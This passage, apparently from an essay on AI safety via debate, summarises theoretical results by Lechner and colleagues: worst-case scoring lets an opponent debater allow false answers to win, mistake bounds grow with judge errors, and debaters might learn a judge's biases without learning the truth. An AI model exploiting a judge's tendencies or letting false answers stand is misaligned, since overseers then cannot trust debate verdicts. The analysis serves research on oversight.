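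Debaters can do worse as opponents than as partners. In one example, each question has one argument that settles it and one that lets the second debater decide the verdict. If the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument, a good opponent will expose the mistake. But a standard method scores opponents by their losses in the worst case. In that case the first debater always has an unbeatable argument, so the second has no reason to make the effort. A quarter of the time, the second debater lets the false answer win, and the first then repeats it forever. Lechner and colleagues fix this example by counting only the losses that a debater could have avoided. In another example, opponents scored this way can still be wrong half the time, while partners make at most one mistake.

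The results are worse when the judge makes errors. If the debate learning dimension is d and the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then on some problems the number of mistakes must grow in proportion to kd. Lechner and colleagues also give a majority-vote method that keeps the average number of mistakes to at most 16kd. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the error rate can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels. A judge ruling on claims based on intuition will probably make more errors than one checking a sum.

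None of this shows that debate can reach the physician's knowledge. In this model, the debater with the true answer to any question has, by definition, arguments that win whatever the opponent replies, but the physician has no such arguments. Debaters might learn from many verdicts that a particular judge tends to believe experienced physicians, but that would only tell them about the judge.
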